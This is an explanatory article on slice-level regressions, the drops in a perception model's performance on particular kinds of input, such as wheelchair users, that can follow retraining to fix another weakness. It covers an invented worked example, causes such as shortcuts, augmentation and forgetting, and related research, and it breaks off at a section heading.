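# Slice-level regressions when perception models are retrained to fix known weaknesses

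## What is a slice-level regression?

A slice-level regression is a real drop in a machine-learning model's performance on one describable kind of input, from one version of the model to the next. The model's average performance may rise at the same time, which makes the drop easy to miss. "Regression" here means getting worse, as it does in software, not the statistical technique.

The problem is most serious where a missed object can lead to an injury. Driverless cars depend on perception models, which are trained to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian here", that the car uses to plan its path. Suppose the model often misses pedestrians at night. The developers gather more night images, retrain the model, and find that it now detects more people overall. It may also have become worse at detecting wheelchair users, but the developers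 won't know unless they measure its performance on wheelchair users separately.

### Models, slices and versions

Developers train a perception model on images in which people have marked the objects, rather than writing rules for recognising objects such as pedestrians. Training adjusts the model's weights (millions of internal numbers) until its output is close to those marks. For a new image, the trained model outputs boxes around likely objects, each with a confidence score, and the developers discard boxes that score below a threshold.

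The measure that matters most for missed pedestrians is recall, the share of the objects present that the model detects:

recall = detected / (detected + missed)

Whether an object counts as detected depends on the matching rule and confidence threshold that evaluators choose. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in European street scenes. They counted a pedestrian as detected if the overlap between the model's box and the marked box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. One detector missed 13% of pedestrians when they kept every box, and 52% when they kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75. Comparing the recall of two model versions therefore requires the same matching rule and a deliberately chosen threshold. Because a model could miss almost no pedestrians by drawing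 boxes everywhere, developers also have to track false alarms separately.

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as night scenes or wheelchair users. The term was in use by 2018, when *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* pointed out that a model's overall performance may not reflect its performance on smaller slices. Because people can interpret and act on slices with a plain description, the paper argued for using them over clusters of similar examples.

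*HiBug2* (2025), a paper on finding the slices where vision models fail, characterises a slice by the model's average performance on it and the number of cases in it. Narrowing a slice can never increase the number of cases, but performance may rise or fall. A model can therefore perform fairly well on wheelchair users overall and very badly on some of them. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) relates that a researcher tested a model on images of a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection. This is a single anecdote without a failure rate, but it is the kind of failure that the average for a broad slice can hide.

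A slice also can't be measured until someone labels the property that defines it. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that widely used driving datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from other pedestrians. The paper's own dataset does, with nine categories, but the people in it are graduate students who acted out using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a parking lot.

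Retraining produces a new version of the model. The straightforward procedure, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), is to return to the general-purpose pretrained model from which developers made the old version and train it on the old and new data combined. Developers can also continue training from the old version's weights. Either way, training replaces the old weights with new ones that the developers don't directly specify.

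### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A developer retrains a pedestrian detector to fix its weakness at night, then runs the old and new versions on the same test images, which contain 10,000 pedestrians. The four slices don't overlap, though real slices usually do. Every wheelchair user is in the last slice, whatever the light or weather, and everyone else is in one of the first three. "Lost" means pedestrians the old version detected and the new one misses, and "gained" means the reverse.

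| Slice | Pedestrians | Old version detects | New version detects | Old recall | New recall | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 8,000 | 7,680 | 7,720 | 96.0% | 96.5% | 120 | 160 |
| Dry night | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 20 | 120 |
| Rain | 600 | 540 | 540 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 25 | 25 |
| Wheelchair users | 400 | 340 | 312 | 85.0% | 78.0% | 40 | 12 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,360 | 9,472 | 93.6% | 94.7% | 205 | 317 |

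The repair raised recall at night by ten points and overall recall from 93.6% to 94.7%. But recall for wheelchair users fell from 85% to 78%, so the new version misses 88 of them, up from 60.

The two results fit together because overall recall is an average in which each slice counts in proportion to its size. In percentage points, the change is

0.80 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × (−7) = 1.12

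Wheelchair users are 4% of the test set, so their seven-point loss lowers overall recall by only 0.28 points. Their recall could have dropped to 50% before the loss cancelled out the gains by day and by night.

The last two columns hold what *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls flips. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Researchers use these counts to score how compatible two versions are. A negative flip is not the same as a slice-level regression, because a slice can have negative flips without losing recall. In the rain slice, the new version misses 25 people whom the old one detected, but recall is unchanged. The dry-day slice has the most negative flips, 120, and its recall went up. Negative flips are not always borderline cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025),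 which deals with image classifiers, notes that in extreme cases they include images that the old model classified correctly with high confidence.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give the comparison a formal shape. For a slice *s*, let *q* be the expected score of a version on inputs from that slice, and take the difference:

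D(s) = q(s, new version) − q(s, old version)

The slice has regressed if D(s) is below zero. D(s) is an expected value over all the wheelchair users the model might encounter under the slice's conditions, and the 400 in the test set are a sample of them. The minus seven points in the table are therefore an estimate of D(s), and the true value could be smaller or larger.

Real updates show the same mixture of gains and losses, at least in language models, where *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions question by question. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics but improved in economics, law and psychology. Qwen 3 got worse in law but improved in the other three. Some of this change would be expected anyway, because a model can only get worse on questions it nearly always gets right and can only improve on those it nearly always gets wrong. But that effect does not depend on subject,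 so it does not explain why one family got worse in physics and the other in law.

### Damage to another slice, and the return of an old failure

A slice-level regression can take two forms, and the table alone does not settle which one it contains.

Perhaps nobody had ever worked on wheelchair users. The old version happened to detect 85% of them, and recall fell as a side effect of retraining to fix the night problem. In that case, the retraining damaged a slice that the developers were not trying to repair. Or perhaps an earlier version detected only 78% of wheelchair users, the developers noticed and raised the figure to 85%, and the latest retraining undid their work. In that case, an old failure has returned. The recall figures before and after the latest retraining are the same in both cases, so the two can only be distinguished by checking the record of earlier versions.

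When an old failure returns, the developers have already named the slice and collected images for it, and they will catch the relapse if they kept those images as a test. But retraining can also damage a slice that nobody has named. Even the formal procedure of Zhang and colleagues, which compares the new version with the old on every slice in a list, covers only slices chosen in advance, and they state that it gives no guarantee for undiscovered ones.

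### Falls that have another explanation

Performance on a slice can also fall when the model is unchanged but the conditions it runs in are different. This is not a regression in the sense used here, because there is no new version. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examines cases where a model moves to a new site, or stays in use for some years, and performance falls much more for some subgroups than for others. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only, then ran them unaltered on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from a second dataset. At night, the standard detection score (mean average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms) fell by as much as 62.9% relative to its clear-weather value, though other differences between the two datasets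 may explain some of that drop.

Running the old version on the new inputs helps show whether a lower score comes from retraining or from a change in the world. Suppose the old version found 85% of wheelchair users in images taken two years ago, and the new version finds 78% in this autumn's images. If the old version also finds 78% in the autumn images, retraining did not cause the fall. If it still finds 85%, the change of version is the likely cause. The table compares both versions on the same images, so a change in the world cannot explain the difference.

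Chance in training can change a model's scores. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model receives the images, so running the same recipe twice on the same data produces somewhat different models. This is called run-to-run variation. In *ReVision3D* (2026), a study of models that find abnormalities in medical scans, two runs of one unchanged recipe scored 0.369 and 0.392 on average over liver and kidney. The gap was wider for the liver alone, at 0.293 against 0.328. *ReVision3D* used the 0.023 difference between the two averages as its noise floor. One change to the recipe then gained exactly 0.023 over the mean of the two runs, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Another gained 0.115, which is easier to distinguish because it is five times the noise floor.

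Small slices are especially prone to drops that arise by chance. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) reports an automatic method for improving the "skills" of a medical AI agent. It involves neither perception nor model retraining, but the same pattern applies. Correct answers rose from 42 to 77 out of 87 tasks, but fell from 10 to 8 out of 13 in one group, the screening of clinical evidence. This looks like the regression in the wheelchair slice. However, the fall came from three tasks lost and one gained, and when the researchers repeated the optimisation three times, the agent solved all 13 tasks every time. A drop that disappears when the procedure is repeated is weak evidence against the procedure. The particular version produced by the first run may still be worse on that slice, and if that version is deployed, its users will encounter the weakness regardless of how other runs turn out.

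### How ordinary software differs

Programmers have long had the same worry. NASA's *SWE-191*, the regression testing entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, warns that "fixed" code often introduces new errors. The standard response is to rerun old tests after every change, including those that once exposed a defect, so that the defect cannot return unnoticed.

Running every test can be expensive, and in ordinary software it is often unnecessary. Programmers first do an impact analysis to work out what a change can affect. If they edit the function that converts miles to kilometres, they can follow the program's dependencies to every part that uses it and select the tests that exercise those parts. Under well-defined conditions, some selection techniques keep every test that would reveal a fault. But tracing has limits even in ordinary software, and NASA requires all safety tests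 to be rerun after even a minor change to safety-critical code.

When a model is retrained, there is usually no code edit to trace. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, where they build robots from several separately trained modules. Retraining a module changes its behavior in ways that no analysis of the source code can detect. In one of their simulated tasks, swapping one trained version of the reaching module for another had effects ranging from a 55-percentage-point gain in the robot's success rate to a 59-point loss.

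This happens because a model uses the same weights across slices. The weights that training adjusts for night scenes also help to produce the output for a wheelchair user at noon. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it to the choice of training data and the settings of the training procedure as well as to the model's inputs. The principle is best read as describing what *can* change. In the invented example, 522 of the 10,000 pedestrians changed status, and the two versions agree on the other 95%. But nobody could have listed the 522 in advance by reading the training code.

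Checking a retrained model also takes more work than checking conventional software. A conventional test usually includes its expected answer, so running the test and judging the result are a single step. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026) observe in *RiskBlend* that running a new version of a machine learning model on another thousand inputs takes almost no effort, but someone has to establish the right answers. Their example is a hospital model whose predictions a physician must review at 10 to 15 minutes a case. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent work is finding street scenes with wheelchair users and marking each person by hand.

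A conventional regression test is also easy to interpret, because a test that used to pass and now fails points to something that needs attention. Applied to each pedestrian, that rule would reject the new detector for missing 205 pedestrians that the old one found, including 20 in the slice that the retraining improved.

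## Why can fixing one slice damage another?

Shared weights explain why retraining on night scenes can change a model's output for a wheelchair user at noon, but they don't explain why the output would get worse. Several things can make it worse, and more than one may happen in the same retraining.

### Competition between slices

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the marks on the training images. The total loss is a sum over slices:

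L = m₁L₁ + m₂L₂ + m₃L₃ + …

Here L₁ is the average loss on slice 1, and m₁ is a multiplier that sets how much slice 1 counts. In ordinary training, the multiplier is the slice's share of the training images. Developers who want a model that works better at night can raise the night multiplier, or show the model each night image several times, which has the same effect.

If developers train both versions on the same images, and each version reaches the lowest total loss possible for that type of model, then any gain at night from a higher multiplier raises the loss on at least one other slice. Otherwise, the new version would have a lower total than the old one under the old multipliers, which is impossible because the old version already had the lowest. By the same reasoning, if the night loss falls by G, the sum of the losses on the other slices, each times its multiplier, must rise by at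 least G times the old night multiplier.

A toy model shows how improving one slice can worsen another. It has one adjustable number, x, with a day loss of x² and a night loss of (1 − x)², so the ideal x is 0 by day and 1 at night. If night scenes are 10% of the training images, training settles on x = 0.1, with a day loss of 0.01 and a night loss of 0.81. If loss multipliers make day and night count equally, training settles on x = 0.5, and both losses are 0.25. If the model instead has two adjustable numbers, one for day scenes and one for night scenes, both losses can reach zero whatever the multipliers are, so the conflict disappears and raising the night multiplier has no benefit.

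Large image networks are often closer to the version with two numbers. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that such networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. If the training loss on night images is already near zero, giving it more weight changes little. The remaining errors come from night scenes unlike those in the training set, and adding more varied night images can reduce them without hurting performance on day scenes.

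Competition is therefore a good explanation for a small network that struggles to fit its training images, but a weaker one for a large network that fits them easily. Even for the small network, the proof concerns training loss, not recall, and a slice's loss can rise just because the model has become less confident about people it still detects. The risk to other slices is greater if the developers continue training on night images alone. The multipliers for those slices are then zero, so nothing in the loss protects them, which is how forgetting arises.

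### Shortcuts that offset each other

A network can fit its training images perfectly while relying on the wrong features. If most pedestrians in the training images are on crosswalks, the white stripes help predict a pedestrian, and the network will learn to use them. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably after deployment.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when developers suppress one shortcut and leave another in place. They built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which a network must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image is a collage with a car in the middle, an urban or rural scene behind it, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow to the right. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car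 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the 8,000 training images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images.

After standard training, a network scored 97.6% on the familiar mix of images, but its accuracy was 69.2 points lower when both the background and the object were misleading. Li and colleagues then tried to suppress shortcuts with methods that alter the training images in general ways, edit a particular shortcut, use labels that record the background or object in each image, or try to infer those labels.

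The methods that use labels gave the clearest results. One of them, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), sorts the training images into groups and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost when each shortcut was misleading.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar mix | Lost: background misleading | Lost: object misleading | Lost: both misleading |
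|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With background labels alone, misleading backgrounds did much less harm, but misleading objects did more than twice as much as before. With object labels alone, the reverse happened. All four label-based methods showed this pattern. With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO reduced all three losses, but its accuracy on the familiar mix fell by six points.

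Methods without labels often had the same trouble. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, reduced the loss from misleading objects to 4.8 points but nearly tripled the loss from misleading backgrounds, to 45.0. Mixup, which blends whole images, avoided the problem but improved both figures only slightly. Methods that infer the labels were at a disadvantage because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time, so a method that examines the network at that point will mostly find the background. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

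Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. The researchers made a test set, ImageNet-W, by laying a similar watermark over ordinary test images. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% on the ordinary images to 49.4% on ImageNet-W.

Here too, suppressing one shortcut sometimes strengthened another. The researchers repainted training images in different styles to make the network depend less on texture. After this training, adding the watermark raised the network's accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 after standard training. This evidence is weaker than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference represents only three images.

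Li and colleagues took their results to mean that suppressing one shortcut makes a network rely more on the others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) showed that the same pattern can appear even when reliance on the others hasn't grown. In Alavi's simplified linear model, each feature raises the right answer's score when it points to that answer and lowers it when it is misleading.

Suppose the car counts for 2, the background for 3 and the nearby object for 4. A sedan on a city street beside a cow scores 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the model gets it right. If retraining removes the background's influence, the score becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and the model gets it wrong. The cow's influence hasn't changed, but the street no longer offsets it. Alavi calls this the loss of "accidental support".

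Meanwhile, the score for a sedan in a field beside a cow rises from 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 to −2, which is still wrong but closer to right. In Alavi's model, suppressing a shortcut can lower accuracy on other groups but never on the worst group. Developers who track only the worst group would miss these drops.

Alavi found the same thing with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Suppressing the background shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Suppressing both shortcuts brought accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%.

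The theory was less accurate in a test with cats, dogs and four artificial shortcuts. Nearly all the significant changes went in the predicted direction, but some groups that the theory predicted would stay the same lost 8.5 points on average. The network was poor at recognising the animals and had been using the shortcuts to get right answers where it would otherwise have failed.

Larger models show a similar tradeoff. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that take both images and text, from the Llama and Qwen families, on images with misleading shortcuts. As the share of such images in the training set rose, the models got better at misleading images, including types they had not been trained on, and worse at ordinary ones.

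Switching to a larger pretrained model does not reliably avoid the problem either. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 pretrained vision-language models on UrbanCars without further training. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Across all the models, worst-group accuracy had almost no correlation with model size (0.05) and a moderate correlation with the amount of training data (0.41). Careful filtering of the data also mattered. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

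### Augmentation that blurs two classes

Developers often use data augmentation, which expands a training set by altering its images, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. This relies on the original label still being correct for the altered image, which may be true for one class but not another.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly severe random crops, until a crop could keep as little as 8% of the image. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on academic gowns fell from 62% to 40%. They averaged 20 runs at each setting, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the drop. The damage could also carry over to a new task. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer on iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes. Cropping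 during pretraining cut accuracy on one of those classes from 70% to 30%.

Such damage affected only a small minority of classes, and the share varied by network. Cropping failed to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on 2.6% of ImageNet classes at 99% confidence, more than the roughly 1% that chance might produce. The share was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, both newer designs.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) attributed much of the harm from augmentation to overlap between classes. For example, a tight crop of a photograph labelled "car" may show only a wheel. Training on such crops of cars makes the network more likely to predict "car" for images of wheels, which lowers accuracy on the class "wheel".

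This explains why one attempted repair made the problem worse. Balestriero and colleagues tried leaving the images of the harmed classes uncropped. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then used milder crops on the classes that the model was wrongly predicting, such as cars. Accuracy on the 50 classes rose to 56.3%, and average accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell by only 0.1 points.

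They also found that much of the reported harm was an artefact of the labels. Many ImageNet photographs could correctly take more than one label, but the original labels allow only one. On the 50 worst-affected classes, strong cropping lowered accuracy by 5 points under the original labels, but by only 1 point when any correct label counted. The best-known example from Balestriero and colleagues was the barn spider, where accuracy fell from 68% to 46%. Under the corrected labels, accuracy on barn spiders is highest with the strongest cropping. Developers should check that a slice's labels are reliable enough for the comparison before treating a fall in accuracy as damage.

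Some of the harm was real. In the worst-affected classes, about half of the confusions were between similar things, such as frying pans and woks, and about a tenth were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examined the same question for augmentation that combines two images. A training method in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reduced the unevenness across classes on five datasets.

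Detectors can also confuse similar classes. *CD-FKD* (2026), a method for training detectors to cope with unfamiliar weather, beat rival methods on bicycles, pedestrians and riders in one set of tests. It did slightly worse on motorcycles, which it confused with bicycles. Because the tests compared different methods, they don't show that augmentation caused the weaker motorcycle result, but a single average for "road users" would hide this kind of trade-off.

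### Added data that brings a new correlation

New images of the weak slice can bring a new shortcut with them, even though collecting images seems safer than altering existing ones. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four public collections, which they treated as four hospitals. They trained networks to recognise a disease from one hospital's images, then trained again with a second hospital's images added. They measured each network's accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals.

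In 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases, the added data lowered accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups. These conditions favoured adding data, because the test included images from the hospital that supplied it.

Diseases are more common in some collections than in others. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. When researchers combine the two, knowing the hospital helps to predict the disease, and a network can easily identify the hospital. Given only an 8 × 8 pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray, a network could tell which of two pairs of hospitals the X-ray came from with 99.6% accuracy.

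A network that uses this shortcut should improve on sick patients from the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients from the hospital with less, but get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found that pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. Adding data almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often did harm with pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to recognise, so a network may gain more from using the hospital as a clue. If that is right, the slices that most need repair are also the most likely to be damaged this way, since developers collect extra data for the objects that their model recognises poorly.

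One remedy is to balance the data so that the disease is equally common at both hospitals, which the researchers did by discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, the balanced data worked better than the unbalanced data in 45, but it beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered accuracy on the worst group in 26, probably because it discarded images.

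A driving dataset could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer collects night images with a new camera, on streets chosen because they have many pedestrians. Traces of the new camera would then predict pedestrians, and the model might miss more people in images from the old camera. Current models have access to such traces. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines the camera information retained by pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that convert images into a form other models can use.

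### One threshold for every slice

Recall on a slice can fall even if retraining leaves the model's confidence scores there unchanged, because developers may apply one threshold to every slice. Suppose retraining raises scores in night scenes, for lamp posts as well as people, but doesn't change the scores for wheelchair users. Night recall improves but false alarms increase, so the developers raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. If 28 of the 400 wheelchair users in the test set have scores between those values, the model no longer reports them, and recall for wheelchair users falls from 85% to 78%.

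The invented table in the first section shows the same fall, but a higher threshold can't fully explain it, because raising a threshold only removes detections and the new version also found 12 wheelchair users whom the old one had missed. Comparing the two versions over a range of thresholds is a more direct check. If the new version can match the old one's recall on wheelchair users without more false alarms in those scenes, the weights have probably not lost the ability to detect them.

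Separate thresholds would solve the problem for some slices. A car can use a light sensor to switch between day and night thresholds, but it would have to recognise a wheelchair user before it could apply a threshold for wheelchair users.

### Closing a gap by levelling down

Setting a separate threshold for each slice can also do damage, because it lets developers close a gap between two slices by lowering recall on the better one. Suppose a company requires daytime and nighttime recall to be within five points of each other, and its model detects 96% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night. The developers could meet the requirement by raising the daytime threshold until daytime recall falls to 85%, which would make pedestrians less safe by day and no safer at night.

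Philosophers call it levelling down when groups are made equal by making the stronger group worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to a common way of choosing models, in which developers require equal performance between groups and then pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. If the weaker group is hard to improve, levelling down is the easiest way to meet it.

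Zietlow and colleagues trained computer vision networks to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. They compared methods meant to equalise performance between people labelled male and people not labelled male, including extra sampling of some groups and penalties for unequal errors. Every existing method they tested lowered accuracy on both groups, and the better-performing group usually lost more.

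They gave two reasons. First, the networks already fitted the training images almost perfectly, so a penalty for unequal errors on those images had little to correct. Second, a method can narrow the gap between the two groups by making the network worse on both, since a network that gives the same answer for every image treats them equally.

More varied data did help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to create new faces by blending real ones. With 10,000 real training images, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9% on the worse-off group and from 89.4% to 89.6% overall, but the gap in recall between the groups grew from 23.2 to 24.7 points. Someone judging by that gap alone would have concluded that the method made things worse. In their main comparison, the synthetic faces raised accuracy but lowered recall, which is a further reason for caution in pedestrian detection.

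The trade-off came back when the researchers also grouped people by whether they had the attribute. Generating extra faces for the weakest group raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% on the full training set, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. These groups conflict more directly because a network that answers "yes" more readily does better on people with eyeglasses and worse on people without them.

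The repairs that did little damage to other slices therefore changed what was causing the errors, such as a lack of variety or the crops that made cars look like wheels, instead of only giving the weak slice more weight. They also avoided creating or exposing another misleading cue, whereas the extra hospitals and the single-shortcut repairs did not. Spare capacity helps, but it can't resolve a conflict over where to draw the line between "yes" and "no".

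Some recent results for driving detectors are encouraging. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) presents a fast detector designed for weather and light it was not trained on. The detector improved on its baseline in all the unfamiliar conditions tested, most of all in night rain. Its standard detection score for pedestrians rose by 4.0 points in night rain and by 1.3 on clear nights, so the gain in the harder condition did not reduce performance in the easier one.

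Synthetic images can also make up for a shortage of real ones. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) turned labelled daytime images into night scenes while keeping the pedestrians in place. Training on these images reduced one detector's miss rate at night from 20% to 16%. Adding a limited number of real night images lowered it to 14%, the same as training on the full set of real ones. These figures cover only night performance, so a developer would still have to test the retrained detector on daytime images.

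Retraining that improves a model overall may do little for its weakest slice. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small detector, YOLOv8, to reproduce the detections of SAM3, a large pretrained model. The detection score rose most, by 32.7 points, on residential streets in direct sunlight. Every model tested, including SAM3, performed worst on unlit highways, so YOLOv8 had the least accurate detections to learn from in the condition where it most needed to improve.

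## Why do old failures come back?

Further training of the old version can overwrite an earlier fix, and starting again from a general pretrained model may fail to recreate it, even with all the old images in the training set. Sometimes a fix disappears because the team has lost the images, labels or settings that produced it.

### How further training undoes a fix

Suppose developers fixed a detector's weakness on wheelchair users last year and now continue training it on night images alone. Nothing in the loss then protects the earlier fix. Each training step computes the gradient of the night loss, which is the direction in weight space that raises that loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way, even if that lowers recall on wheelchair users. Researchers call such a drop forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

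Not every step does harm. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used the angle between two gradients to tell which steps do. For a small step,

change in old loss ≈ −(step size) × (new gradient · old gradient)

If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, the dot product in the second bracket is positive, and a training step that lowers the loss on night scenes also lowers the loss on wheelchair users. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, the dot product is negative and the same step raises the loss on wheelchair users.

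The toy model in the previous section, with a day loss of x² and a night loss of (1 − x)², shows how the damage builds up. At x = 0.5, both losses are 0.25. Further training on night images alone pushes x towards 1. By x = 0.75, the night loss has fallen by 0.19 and the day loss has risen by 0.31. Moving x from 0.75 to 1 lowers the night loss by only another 0.06 but raises the day loss by another 0.44.

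### Backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks since the model learned them. If each repair counts as a task, and R(i, j) is recall on slice j after update i, then backward transfer after T updates is

BWT = [(R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1)

A negative value means that later updates have damaged earlier repairs, on average. Suppose the invented detector from the first section reached its latest version through three updates:

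| After update | Wheelchair users | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to repair wheelchair users | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| 2, to repair rain | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| 3, to repair night | 78% | 90% | 90% |

Recall on wheelchair users has fallen by ten points since its repair, and recall in rain hasn't changed, so

BWT = [(78 − 88) + (90 − 90)] / 2 = −5 points

This figure is an average, so a gain elsewhere can hide a loss. A ten-point gain in rain would have brought it to zero. But it does use the right starting point. Comparing the third version only with the second would show a seven-point fall and miss the three points already lost. Losses over several updates can undo a repair, even if none is large enough to stop a release.

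Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 tasks in turn, each consisting of 1,000 handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle. Backward transfer was −8 points with one pass through each task's images and −40 with five, in line with the toy model. After five passes, average accuracy over all the tasks was 43%. The same network reached 89% when the researchers shuffled the 20 tasks together, so it had enough capacity to learn them all, and the loss came from training on them one after another.

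### Forgetting in detectors and pretrained models

Object detectors can forget even more. In *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on ten object classes and then on ten others. Its detection score on the first ten fell to 9.5, compared with 76.9 for a detector trained on all 20 classes together.

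Missing labels explain much of that collapse. In the second stage, the images had labels only for the new classes, so objects from old classes counted as background and the detector learned to ignore them. In a harder test that added classes five at a time, the detector scored 0.5 on the first five after plain fine-tuning. Filling in the missing labels with the earlier detector's output raised the score to 46.6. Training on all the classes together gave 73.6, so some forgetting remains even with better labels.

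Wu and colleagues also swapped parts between earlier and later versions to find where the forgetting occurred. The later versions still proposed boxes around the old objects and placed them accurately, but the classifier, which decides what each box contains, had deteriorated. A pedestrian detector would still miss a person if it labelled a well-placed box "background", but the finding suggests that the network had kept much of what it had learned about the old objects.

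This may be why one attempt at fine-tuning did no visible harm. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) describes adapting YOLOv8 to recognise kinds of fruit by adding new output layers and keeping the original ones for its 80 or so everyday classes. The model's score on the everyday classes stayed at 36.7%, even when the researchers retrained many of the shared layers. A developer repairing night detection doesn't have that protection, because the same output layers handle pedestrians by night, by day and in wheelchairs. But all of these keep the label "pedestrian", so the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw overstates the risk.

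The problem persists when training starts from a large pretrained model. *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning such vision models on one task often makes them forget concepts needed for others. The amount of forgetting correlated closely with how far fine-tuning had shifted the overall distribution of the model's internal features, and less closely with the simple distance between old and new features.

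A more extreme case comes from robotics. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, only on recordings of robot movements. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is a different failure from no longer recognising objects. Mixing in an equal amount of general image data did not prevent the decline, so replaying old data does not always prevent forgetting. Researchers are now studying the same problem in driving. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) deals with forgetting in fine-tuned driving models, and *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for repeated updates to the learned planners that choose a car's path.

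### Forgetting within a single training run

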